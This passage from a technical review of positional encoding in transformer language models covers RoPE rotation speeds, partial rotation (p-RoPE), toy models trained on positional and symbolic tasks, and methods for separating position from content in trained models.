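Slow rotation eventually disrupts even these channels. Over 8,000 tokens, pair 119 turns by about a quarter of a circle, and with the vectors above, the marker's product is still about +21. It would become negative at a distance of about 11,000 tokens, and ordinary tokens more than about 12,000 places back would get positive products. Gemma 7B never handles distances this long, so its head still works. Barbero and colleagues prove that any head with a single rotation speed fails in the same way if the text is long enough, because some ordering of the tokens makes it attend to the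 wrong one. Their proof doesn't establish how long the text must be, and real heads have many speeds.

This gives a different reason for raising the base in models that read long texts. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over Llama 3's 128,000 tokens. With a base of 500,000, it makes about one twenty-fifth of a turn, so distance barely affects a match in that pair anywhere in the text.

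### Removing some of the rotations

If slow pairs carry content, a model shouldn't need to rotate them. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, separately on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the models' perplexity on text held back from training, where lower is better.

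| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| All (RoPE) | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All, with a base of 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so these differences may be noise. It is safer to conclude that the slowest rotations brought no clear benefit at a text length of 8,192 tokens. Barbero and colleagues expect stopping them to help more in longer texts but lacked the resources to test this.

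Other rows fit less well with a simple division between fast positional pairs and slow semantic ones. Stopping the fastest quarter removes every speed above about 0.1 radians per token, including those that Gemma 7B's positional heads use most. Yet this model did about as well as ordinary RoPE on Wikipedia and only 0.4% worse on FlanV2. Trained models therefore seem able to manage without the fastest pairs, although they use them when available. Perhaps this model's heads found previous tokens with slower pairs and longer vectors, or with help from the causal mask.

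Medium-speed pairs also matter more than you would expect from their short vectors. Rotating only the fastest quarter of pairs closed 83% of the gap between NoPE and RoPE on Wikipedia, and closing the rest required speeds between about 0.1 and 0.001 radians per token. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the medium-speed pairs may have a function their analysis missed.

Google has since adopted p-RoPE. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, use ordinary RoPE with a base of 10,000, while the global layers, which attend to the whole text, rotate only a quarter of their pairs, with a base of 1,000,000. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 50 local layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and 10 global layers in the 31-billion-parameter version.

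Rotating only part of each query and key is an older idea, and Barbero and colleagues cite GPT-NeoX-20B and DeepSeek-V2 as examples. The usual version spreads the full range of speeds over the pairs that rotate. Gemma 4 instead calculates the speeds as if all the pairs rotated and then stops the slower pairs from rotating, according to *gemma4 rope*, a documentation page for vLLM, which is software that runs language models. The slowest rotating pair in a global layer therefore turns by about 0.03 radians per token and completes a circle about every 200 tokens, although the model can read 256,000 tokens.

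Barbero and colleagues got better results from rotating 75% of pairs than 25%, but they used the same setting in every layer. Gemma 4's local layers still rotate every pair, so its global layers may need less positional information. Google DeepMind also had a practical reason for the change. Most Gemma 4 models save memory in the global layers by using the same vectors as keys and values, but RoPE rotates only keys. If only a quarter of each key rotates, the model stores only that quarter twice. This takes the memory of 1.25 vectors instead of 2, which matches the 37.5% saving that Google DeepMind reports. Gemma 4's use of p-RoPE is therefore weak evidence that slow pairs carry meaning.

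### Content or long distances?

In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) propose that training selects speeds to match the distances over which earlier text helps with prediction. They reject the idea that slow pairs are semantic. A slow pair still makes the score depend on distance, only more gradually, so a model might use it to locate information spread over thousands of tokens.

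They measure how well a speed g separates a distance r from zero by 1 − cos(gr). This value grows until the pair has made half a turn, at r = π/g, and then falls, so longer distances start to give the same values as shorter ones. If all the useful information lies within W tokens, the fastest speed that avoids this overlap is π/W. For W = 100, that is 0.03 radians per token. For W = 5,000, it is 0.0006, which is where Gemma 7B's band of long vectors begins.

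To test the rule, Wu and colleagues trained a small two-layer model on sequences of noisy numbers. Each sequence was divided into blocks, the numbers within each block shared a hidden value, and the model had to reproduce the number 16 places back. Longer blocks shifted the model towards slower pairs, even though the target stayed at the same distance. For blocks of length B, the model's average speed was about 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. They also trained 12-layer language models on artificial maths problems and found that longer problems led to slower speeds. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that the speeds used by a one-head model similarly varied with the size of the window that held the target.

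In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Wu and colleagues found that all speeds had about equal weight before training and that slow ones dominated afterwards, with nearly the same pattern on general instructions as on maths problems. They consider their measure an improvement on vector lengths because it comes from the attention score. For each pair of coordinates, they average a² + b², where

a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁

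But a² + b² equals |q|²|k|², so this measure is the square of the bound Barbero and colleagues used. Both measures also count contributions that have no effect on the attention weights. If a pair adds 10 to every token's score, it looks important by either measure, but the softmax cancels it.

The matching rule explains why training on longer texts shifts a model towards slower pairs, which a fixed division between position and meaning doesn't explain. But the rule accounts less well for the very slowest pairs. Tokens in Gemma 7B's texts are at most about 8,000 places apart, so the speeds it predicts never fall below about 0.0004 radians per token. Yet the apostrophe head relies on pair 119, which turns at about half that speed. The p-RoPE results also suggest that models gain little from rotating pairs this slow. Plausibly, medium and moderately slow pairs encode broad ranges of distance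 while the slowest serve as nearly position-free channels, but nobody has tested this division directly in a large trained model.

Such a test would have to change particular rotation speeds in a trained model and predict the effect. Wu and colleagues did a simple version of this with another small model. They trained it on sequences of eight pairs of items, in which the answer was always near the middle and therefore at the same distance from the end. When they doubled the sequence length, the model still attended to the position at the original distance from the end. When they also halved every rotation speed, its attention moved in the predicted direction, towards the middle of the longer sequence.

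Slowing the rotations in Llama 2 7B had a drawback that also fits the theory. Wu and colleagues tested the model on long lists of short arithmetic problems. At the original rotation speeds, it did well up to its limit of 4,096 tokens and failed beyond that. At slower speeds, it solved some problems in longer lists but was less accurate at every length up to that limit. Arithmetic requires aligning digits exactly, and slower rotation makes neighbouring positions harder to distinguish.

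RoPE's standard rotation speeds may not suit language well. *LeRoPE* (2026) lets training adjust them, adding 32 parameters per model, and reports better results at every size from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, ordinary RoPE needed 3.4% more computation to match LeRoPE. In small models, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) controls success on positional and symbolic tasks by restricting which speeds an attention head can use.

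### Predicting a head's role from its weights

All these measurements require running a model on some text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a score that needs only the weights. Let W_Q and W_K be the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, and let R(Δ) be the rotation for a distance Δ. The score, called ρ, is the average over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle, of

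‖W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

The denominator measures how strongly the head compares tokens without rotation, and the numerator measures how much rotation changes that comparison. For an idealised head that uses only one pair and weighs its two coordinates equally, each term in the average is 2 − 2cos(gΔ). With texts of up to 4,096 tokens, ρ is about 1.9 for the fastest pair and 0.02 for the slowest. The score therefore summarises from the weights which rotation speeds a head uses most.

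Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved like an induction head on repeated random sequences. Induction heads match an earlier occurrence of the current token, wherever it is, so their ρ should be low. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were always among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, and in TinyLlama 1.1B they were among the lowest 7%.

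These correlations are strong for a measure that uses no text, but they don't identify a head's type. Many heads with low scores aren't induction heads, and Bento tested no other kind. Bento also describes ρ as a head's capacity to use position, which may go unused.

The diagonal heads show why weights alone may mislead. Their behaviour depends on a direction shared by all token vectors, which the head's matrices turn into nearly constant queries or keys. A calculation from W_Q and W_K alone gives this direction the same weight as any other. A head could therefore have a low ρ overall and still be strongly positional on the vectors it receives. Combining the weights with the average token vector, or with a sample of real ones, would address this, but the method would then need data.

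Bento also used ρ to decide which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that adjusts RoPE's speeds for longer texts. Applying YaRN to every head in Mistral 7B raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. Changing fewer heads would probably raise perplexity less regardless of which heads were chosen, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half.

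## Small models trained on tasks that need position

In ordinary text, a head that attends to the previous token may be following its position, its content or both. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by training a small model on an artificial task where they control whether the right answer depends on a token's position or its content. They can also change only one factor, such as the rotation speeds or the starting weights. The results show what training produces under those conditions, but researchers need to test separately whether a large language model does the same.

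### Scoring heads by swapping tokens

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* classifies heads by how their attention changes when tokens swap positions. On a given text, a head is positional if its scores depend only on each key's position, so its attention stays at the same positions when the tokens move, and symbolic if its scores depend only on each key's content, so its attention moves with the tokens.

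Suppose a head gives "red", "blue" and "green" attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the experimenter swaps "red" and "green". A positional head still gives 0.7 to the first place, which now holds "green". A symbolic head gives 0.7 to "red", which is now in third place. To grade the heads in between, the paper compares the weights at the two swapped places before and after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the old weights, (0.7, 0.1), and the new ones. The symbolic score is the similarity between the old weights in reverse order, (0.1, 0.7), and the new ones. The positional head therefore has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.28, and the symbolic head has the reverse. A head that gave both places 0.4 after the swap would score 0.8 on both. The final scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps between places with very different weights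 count most.

A head that attends evenly to every token rates as both highly positional and highly symbolic, because swapping equal weights changes nothing. The paper proves that only such a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic at once. The variance of a head's attention scores can't exceed A + B, where A is the average squared change in a score when a different token takes the same position, and B is the average squared change when the same token moves to a different position. If A and B are both zero, all the scores are equal, and so are the attention weights.

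The paper applied the scores to Gemma 2 2B, using 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic, and small Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 models showed the same division. But the scores describe a head's behaviour on a particular prompt. Behaviour was mostly symbolic when the question concerned the first sentence, and became more positional as the relevant sentence moved closer to the end.

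The paper also scored each rotating pair of coordinates separately. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, moderately fast pairs behaved positionally, and the fastest scored high on both measures, which implies nearly even attention. Arithmetic explains some of this. The slowest pairs turn so little that their scores can hardly depend on position. The fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens, roughly one sentence, and the paper averaged attention over whole sentences. This averaging would hide any preference for a particular token, such as the one Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B's previous-token head. The result for moderately fast pairs is more informative, because arithmetic alone doesn't make them insensitive to content.

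### Limiting the rotation speeds

The same paper tested whether rotation speeds cause these behaviours by training models with one layer, one head and a single rotating pair. In the index task, the model read 32 tokens and then a number, and had to output the token at that position. In the retrieval task, it read symbol-number pairs and then one of the symbols, and had to output the matching number. A symbolic head can't solve the index task, because swapping two earlier tokens leaves its output unchanged but can change the right answer. A positional head can't solve the retrieval task unless a feed-forward block compensates in a rather artificial way.

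The paper trained a separate model at each of ten speeds, from no rotation to one full turn over the 33 tokens (0.19 radians per token). Index models did well only at the faster speeds, and retrieval models only at the slower ones. Since only the speed differed, this is direct evidence that the available speeds limit what a head can learn. The faster speeds are fast only relative to the length of the text, since even the highest is well below the fastest speed in a standard RoPE model.

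When the speed was too slow for the index task, the models made the most mistakes on answers in the middle of the text. In the paper's construction for this task, the score at position i is the cosine of g(j − i), where j is the right position and g is the speed. A target in the middle has nearby positions that score almost as high on both sides, while a target at either end has them on only one. With 32 tokens and half a turn over the text, the right token gets a weight of about 0.065 at an end and 0.043 in the middle. The paper notes that this resembles "lost in the middle", the tendency of large models to miss information halfway through a long text, but results from a head with one speed can't establish that the cause is the same. Retrieval models with too fast a speed did best in the middle.

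A third task required both kinds of information. The queried symbol appeared more than once, with different numbers, and the model had to return the number from its last appearance. Models with one rotation speed failed, but a head with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair succeeded. In the paper's construction, the unrotated pair scores the match, and the rotating pair adds a small bonus for being close, which breaks the tie between matching symbols. Such a head, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, is positional in one part and symbolic in another.

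### Jumping back and matching letters

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) extended this work to a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer. They trained one copy on a number task and another on a letter task. Each sequence had 17 tokens and took one to four steps to solve.

In the number task, each number is how many places the model must jump back. In "k m p r 2 4 1 2", the final 2 leads back two places to the 4, which leads back four places to the answer, "m". In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and a letter in second place leads to the earlier pair that starts with that letter. In "a3 c2 dc ea gd", the final "gd" leads to "dc", which leads to the answer, "c2". Both tasks require the model to follow the same kind of chain, but the links depend on distance in the number task and on matching symbols in the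 letter task.

Both scores were high at the start of training, when every head attended almost evenly. During training, heads became pure, meaning one score was high and the other low, and accuracy reached its maximum only after that. The number model developed positional and symbolic heads, while the letter model developed only symbolic ones. Positional heads appeared one after another in the number model, which learned one-step problems first and longer ones later. The letter model learned all four lengths at almost the same time, when the head in its last layer became symbolic. The timing suggests that the models needed pure heads, but it was observed in only one training run per task and doesn't establish cause.

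Urrutia and colleagues identified three operations from attention patterns on correctly solved problems. The main one in the number task, which they call Index, looks back from each number by that many places and copies the token there if it is a letter. One application turns "k m p r 2 4 1 2" into "k m p r p m 1 2". The last token is still 2 because the token two places back was a number. After a second application it becomes "m". The model therefore completes the last jump first and carries the answer forward. Retrieval, used in the letter task, replaces each letter pair with the pair it points to. Reflexive leaves a token as it is, so that later layers can pass the answer on. Either a positional or a symbolic head could do this, but the trained models used symbolic heads.

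A single rotating pair is enough to build Index. The construction is the one that Barbero and colleagues used for a previous-token head, except that the current token now sets the distance. All keys are the same vector, and each number has its own query, turned back by that many steps. The value matrix copies letters and ignores numbers. For Retrieval, each letter gets its own angle, so that a query and a key line up when their letters match. If the letters are m places apart in the alphabet and the tokens r places apart in the text, the score is

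cos(ωm + gr)

where ω is a full circle divided by the number of letters.

The trained number model resembles the Index construction. For one example, Urrutia and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of layer 1 in the rotating pair that contributed most to its attention. The keys pointed in similar directions, and the queries for different numbers fanned out. They made this comparison by eye, but the rotation speeds in the two models are also consistent with this resemblance. The number model's first four layers averaged 0.87 to 1 radian per token, and its last seven averaged about 0.005. No layer of the letter model averaged more than 0.09.

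### Why longer inputs break the number task

Urrutia and colleagues then lengthened the sequences by adding distractor tokens at the beginning, before the part that held the answer. The steps to the answer stayed the same. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, about 50 times the training length. The number model could barely handle longer sequences.

They explain the difference by the gap between the highest attention score and the runner-up, which they call the discrepancy. For n tokens and vectors of length 1, they prove the following limits for their two constructions:

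Index: gap ≤ the smaller of 1 − cos g and 2π²/n²

Retrieval: gap ≤ 1 − cos(ω − ng)

The n² in the Index limit comes from false matches that a single speed allows, since a longer text contains more distances close to a whole number of turns. With eight letters and speeds similar to those of the trained models, the limit for Index falls from 0.068 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100, while the limit for Retrieval falls only from 0.26 to 0.13.

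Long-range positional heads are still possible despite these limits, because real heads can combine several speeds to rule out false matches. Training on 17 tokens doesn't penalize false matches farther away than that, which may explain the number model's failure better than these limits do.

The trained letter model performed better than its construction would. At the calculation's speed of 0.0027 radians per token, a key 291 tokens away has rotated by the angle between neighboring letters, so a wrong letter would match perfectly. The trained model still worked at 850 tokens, so it must have relied on more than this single pair.

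### How starting values shape a position table

Small models also help explain why training produces a regular position table only in some cases. In *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 4 × 4 puzzles similar to Sudoku, in which each symbol can appear only once in every row and column. The model received the grid as a sequence of 16 tokens and had to learn which tokens shared a row or column. It had four layers with one head each and no causal mask.

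Ito and colleagues varied only σ, the spread of the random numbers in the table before training. Models with every value of σ solved the training puzzles, but accuracy on new puzzles was 96% when σ was 0.2, 89% at the usual value of 1 and 38% at 2. Guessing would give 25%. A fixed encoding of the true rows and columns reached 98%, RoPE 81% and ordinary sinusoids 78%.

The tables that worked best were also the easiest to interpret. The direction of a learned table's axes is arbitrary, so Ito and colleagues rotated each table to fit the fixed row-and-column encoding as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance. Across the values of σ, this distance had a correlation of −0.98 with accuracy on new puzzles.

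Their explanation draws on a theory of simpler networks. If the weights start large, a network can fit its training data by changing them only slightly, so the table stays close to its random start. If they start small, training has to create the differences between positions and can shape them to suit the task. Large position vectors may also do harm by outweighing the token vectors that the model adds to them, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The smallest value isn't always the best. Accuracy was slightly lower at 0.1 than at 0.2, which Ito and colleagues attribute to Adam, the training algorithm they used.

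Small starting values also helped in a simulated network of 15 nodes and with brain scans divided into 360 regions. In both cases, the learned position vectors grouped nodes or regions from the same known network. The size of the starting values might therefore have affected whether GPT-2's table formed a helix, but nobody seems to have tested this. Ito and colleagues suggest that standard encodings may be better for ordinary next-word prediction.

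### Where the positional work ends up

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Positional Encoding in Transformers*, compared RoPE, which multiplies content by position, with additive encodings and no positional encoding (NoPE). They trained six-layer models to report the distance between two trigger words, which requires recognising the words and relating their positions. RoPE learned fastest and reached 92.6% on new examples. The additive position table came second, and NoPE reached only 3.5%. On a second task, counting trigger words regardless of position, NoPE did better than RoPE, with 77.7% against 69.4%.

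Gu and colleagues then switched off one head at a time. In the RoPE model, removing a single head in an early layer greatly reduced accuracy on the distance task. No head was as important in the counting task, or in models with position tables, distance biases or NoPE. When they gave the RoPE model a position table as well, the first layer no longer had a critical head, but later layers did.

They also tested multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design from DeepSeek. Each MLA head adds together two comparisons of query and key, one rotated and one unrotated, each with its own weights. This model reached 88.3% on the distance task and 97.4% on the counting task, and no single head was essential. A researcher who looks for positional processing by removing heads could therefore find an obvious location in one model and none in another that performs almost as well.

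The theory behind these experiments is less convincing. Gu and colleagues argue that multiplying content by position narrows the range of the score matrix's eigenvalues, which makes training faster and more stable, but they only assume that fast learning concentrates the work in a few early heads. Their derivation also treats RoPE as a single positional factor applied to the whole content score, although each rotating pair has its own factor. If two pairs contribute 1 and −1 before rotation, their sum is 0. After they rotate at different speeds, the sum is usually no longer 0, which a single factor could not produce because multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

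Even within one head, much of RoPE may go unused. *AdaRoPE* trains a model with one layer and one head to decide whether a marked token is inside a particular window of text. For a window 32 tokens wide, a head with four rotating pairs of dimensions relied mainly on the second-fastest pair. With RoPE's usual base of 10,000, this pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, so half a turn takes about 31 tokens, close to the width of the window. But the pair returns to the same angle about every 63 tokens, which could lead the model to judge that a marked token is inside the window when it is not. When training could also adjust the rotation speeds, the head used all four pairs and the model became more accurate.

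### Predictions tested on large models

Urrutia and colleagues expected that large models would also be worse at looking things up by position than by symbol as inputs grow longer. They gave one-step versions of both tasks to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The prompts contained instructions and worked examples, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

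| Length | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Sonnet 3.7, number | Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 87 | 40 | 92 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |
| 300 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

The predicted gap appeared in all three models, and on the longest number problems they did little better than guessing one of 26 letters. However, the choice of models favoured this result, because a model had to score at least 85% on the letter task at length 16 to qualify, with no such requirement for the number task. GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 3.7 were already poor at the number task with 12 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. The jumps also seem to have grown with the list, so a model might have to count back 200 items, whereas the small model's jumps stayed within the range it had seen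 in training. The results match the predicted behaviour, but they don't show whether any head in these models works like the Index construction.

*AdaRoPE* found that attention in one first-layer head of Llama 3 8B covered hundreds of tokens and drew on the rotating pairs fairly evenly, while a head near the end of the model concentrated on one or two tokens and used only a few pairs. The paper also trained language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters in which each head could adjust its own rotation speeds, and deeper layers learned slower ones. This fits the shift from positional to symbolic heads that the swap test found in Gemma 2.

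Small models with one head per layer are easy to read partly because only that head can do attention's work in its layer. Most large models have many heads in each layer, and several could share a single jump back. Each might then get a mixed score, and removing one might have little effect. The number of heads can also change what a model learns. Ito and colleagues found that models with two or four heads per layer did worse on new puzzles than models with one. Urrutia and colleagues found that even models with one head per layer sometimes learned shortcuts that took more than one step in a layer.

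The closest match in a language model to the toy mechanism is in the first head of layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one of that head's rotating pairs of dimensions, the keys point in similar directions and the queries spread out, much as in the one-layer index model. But the head has 128 such pairs and relies mostly on the slowest, and the model has 207 other heads.

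## Attempts to separate position from content inside a model

Researchers can't control position and content in ordinary text as they can in an artificial task, so they have to separate the two afterwards in the trained language model's internal vectors. Yedidia did this for GPT-2 with a text of one repeated word, in which only position varies. In real texts both vary, and the simplest way to separate them is to average the vectors over many texts.

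### Averaging over texts and positions

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, run a model on many texts of equal length and record the residual stream at a given layer. They write the vector for text c at position t as a sum of four parts:

h(c, t) = mean + pos(t) + ctx(c) + remainder(c, t)

The mean is the average of all the vectors. The position part, pos(t), is the average over all texts at position t, minus the mean. The context part, ctx(c), is the average over all positions in text c, minus the mean. The remainder is what is left of a vector after subtracting the mean and both parts. Statisticians use the same arithmetic in two-way analysis of variance, for example to separate the effects of soil and fertiliser on crop yields.

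A table with two texts, two positions and single numbers instead of vectors shows how this works.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 |
| Text B | 5 | 7 |

The mean is 4, the position parts are −1 and +1, and the context parts are −2 and +2. These add up to every entry with no remainder (7 is 4 + 1 + 2). If the 7 is changed to 11, the mean becomes 5, the position parts −2 and +2, and the context parts −3 and +3. The sums are then 0 and 4 for text A and 6 and 10 for text B, which leaves remainders of +1 and −1 for text A and −1 and +1 for text B. Moving from position 1 to position 2 now adds 2 in text A and 6 in text B, so no single position effect fits both texts.

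The 11 may be there because the model combined position with content, or because text B has an unusual word in second place, but we can't tell which from the arithmetic. A token's identity varies with both text and position, so most of it ends up in the remainder too. The method therefore isolates the average positional signal, but it doesn't separate token identity from any mixture of position and content. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is "not negligible" and contains token-specific information, and they leave its study to future work.

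### What the averages look like

In GPT-2, the position parts lie in about 11 dimensions and trace a smooth, often spiral curve in layer after layer. Song and Zhong argue that the residual stream, which carries vectors forward, can't fully explain this consistency, because the average length of GPT-2's vectors grows more than a hundredfold and the vectors at layers 0 and 1 are nearly perpendicular. The table gives two of their measurements on web text, averaged over layers.

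| Model | Positional encoding | Relative size of the position part | Similarity of position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Position table | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Position table | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The relative size compares the strongest single direction among the position parts with the strongest among the full vectors, so 0.84 doesn't mean position makes up 84% of GPT-2's residual stream. The smaller values for BLOOM and Llama 2 are unsurprising, since neither model adds position vectors to the stream. Llama 2's value also varies with the text, from 0.07 on Wikipedia articles to 0.21 on code.

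Song and Zhong conclude that position and context are nearly perpendicular in all these models, but the last column supports this only for GPT-2 and BERT. They report a value of about 0.1 for random vectors, and BLOOM and Llama 2 are both above it. So the two parts are easiest to separate in models with a position table, a design most developers have abandoned.

They also excluded the first token, whose large share of the attention distorted their measurements, and the last layer, where the position part mostly disappears. Excluding the first token makes the curve cleaner, but that token is an attention sink and a likely reference point for counting, so some of the most important positional computation may begin there.

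The small number of dimensions and the spiral shape probably have the same cause. Song and Zhong prove that if the similarity between position vectors changes smoothly with the two positions, a few low-frequency waves can closely approximate it. A sum of a few such waves has few dimensions and curves gently. In GPT-2, the ten lowest-frequency waves account for over 99% of the similarity pattern. The theorem doesn't explain why training makes the pattern smooth.

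A position average could also reflect what texts usually contain at each point, such as titles near the beginning. To check this, Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on random tokens and still found a smooth curve in about 10 dimensions. GPT-2 gave a similar result on computer code, which its developers had not trained it on.

The position averages were not smooth in a small model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits. They had abrupt breaks, and the ten slowest waves accounted for only about half of the pattern. Neighbouring characters in an addition problem can have very different functions, such as the last digit of one number and the plus sign after it, so there is less reason for their positions to look alike. The model got over 99% of sums right on numbers like those in its training, but under 20% on numbers with fewer than five digits. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness caused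 this failure, but they didn't smooth the vectors and measure the effect, so the training data could have caused both.

### Splitting attention scores by averages

Song and Zhong can apply the four-term expansion of the attention score at any layer once the position parts are known. Previously, it could be applied only at the input. They treat both the context part and the remainder as content. For heads involved in induction in GPT-2, the position-position term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content-content term accounts for attention to an earlier copy of the current token and to the token that followed that copy.

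In the second result, the induction head finds "turtle" because an earlier head has written a record of "ninja" at that position. That record depends on word order, but it differs from text to text, so averaging classifies it as content. The term therefore shows what the induction head compares, but not the positional step that moved the information into place.

The averages also line up with the weights. Let A again be the matrix that combines a head's query and key matrices with the scaling factor. In many GPT-2 heads, Song and Zhong find that it is roughly

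A ≈ V L Vᵀ + D + noise

The columns of V are the main directions of the position parts, L is a small matrix of about 20 by 20, and D is a diagonal matrix. If D's diagonal entries were all equal, and position and content were exactly perpendicular, the two mixed terms of the score would vanish. A head could then handle position and content independently. Song and Zhong call this an ideal scenario, and their evidence comes from plots in which large entries tend to fall in the positional corner of the matrix.

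They also offer an explanation of why so many heads attend locally. If a head's positional score is highest at the current token and changes smoothly, the tokens just before it must also score highly. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the score peaks at the current token for over 80% of positions. This fits heads that attend broadly to recent text, but it doesn't explain how a head like L4H11 attends specifically to the previous token and not the current one.

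### Positional kernels

Separating the parts of a score doesn't yet give the attention that each part would produce, because the softmax comes afterwards. A positional kernel deals with this. Suppose the key at position j is a fixed position vector Pⱼ plus a content vector Eⱼ. Then

e^(qᵢᵀkⱼ/√d) = e^(qᵢᵀPⱼ/√d) · e^(qᵢᵀEⱼ/√d)

The positional kernel is the softmax of the scores qᵢᵀPⱼ/√d alone. It gives the attention pattern that would result if every visible token had the same content. Multiplying each entry of the kernel by the token's content factor, then rescaling the results to sum to one, recovers the real attention weights. For example, a kernel might give three tokens, ordered from farthest to nearest, weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the first token matches the query so well that its content factor is 10 and the others have a factor of 1, the final weights are about 0.53, 0.16 and 0.32,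 so the farthest token receives the most attention.

Taking the softmax also removes any constant shared by all the positional scores, which has no effect on attention.

The kernels in the smallest GPT-2 have three recurring shapes: sharply local, slowly declining and almost flat. Researchers had classed heads 1, 5 and 10 in the first layer as duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current word, but their kernels differ. Heads 1 and 10 have declining kernels, so they mainly find nearby copies, while head 5 searches the whole text almost evenly. Heads 1 and 10 were also more active than head 5 when GPT-2 predicted who received the drink in the "Mary and John" sentence, where the repeated name is only a few words back. Head 5 may be more useful for finding distant repetitions that later induction heads can use.

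The effective token count measures how widely a kernel is spread. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so a kernel spread evenly over m tokens has a count of m, and one with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a count of about 2.7. Counting layers from zero, many heads in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-2 have low counts, which is consistent with the previous-token heads L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. Three known induction heads in layer 5 have nearly flat kernels, as expected for heads that attend to a match wherever it occurs. Many heads in layer 1 have broad kernels, and some do little except average over the text. Yedidia's explanation of the second helix requires early heads of this kind, although the kernels don't show that these particular heads write it.

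Dividing out position can also make content easier to interpret. Six first-layer heads have similar, slowly declining kernels and respond only weakly to particular words. Each head's softmax denominator is fairly steady within a passage of prose, so treating it as a constant gives an error of at most about 25% for the worst heads. Under this approximation, the heads' combined input to a neuron in the next feed-forward block is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, weighted by the shared kernel. About 100 of the block's 3,072 neurons receive large contributions, and most of these respond to a topic, a language or a sentiment.

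One of these neurons distinguishes British from American English. The passages that activate it most are price lists full of pound signs, so a researcher who looked only at those would probably label it a currency neuron. The weights show that it also responds to British spellings and references, and responds in the opposite direction to American ones.

This approach works best in the first layer, where each position vector is fixed apart from small changes in LayerNorm's scale. In later layers, one can estimate Pⱼ by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts, which is Song and Zhong's method applied to keys. The estimate assumes that content is the same on average at every position. The first few tokens violate this assumption because many heads use them as attention sinks, so they must be excluded. A more basic difficulty is that later layers may track positions that depend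 on the text, such as the number of the current sentence. Token 60 might be in the second sentence of one text and the fifth of another, and no fixed vector for index 60 can represent both. Averaging over texts would largely erase such a signal, so later-layer kernels are only a rough guide.

RoPE weakens the method further, because the effect of distance depends on both the query and the key. A single kernel for each query is still a reasonable summary if the keys hardly vary, as in some of the heads with diagonal patterns that Cheng and colleagues studied.

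### Neurons that respond to position

Researchers have also looked for position in individual components. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined the feed-forward neurons of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In OPT, a neuron is either off, with an output of exactly zero, or on. They measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is on. If f is the share of all tokens at which it is on, and fₚ the share at position p, the measure is the average over positions of

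fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f))

A neuron that is always on at half the positions and always off at the others scores 0.69 with natural logarithms, and one that ignores position scores 0. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05. This is a fairly loose test, since a neuron that is on for 66% of tokens in the first half of a text and 34% in the second would pass.

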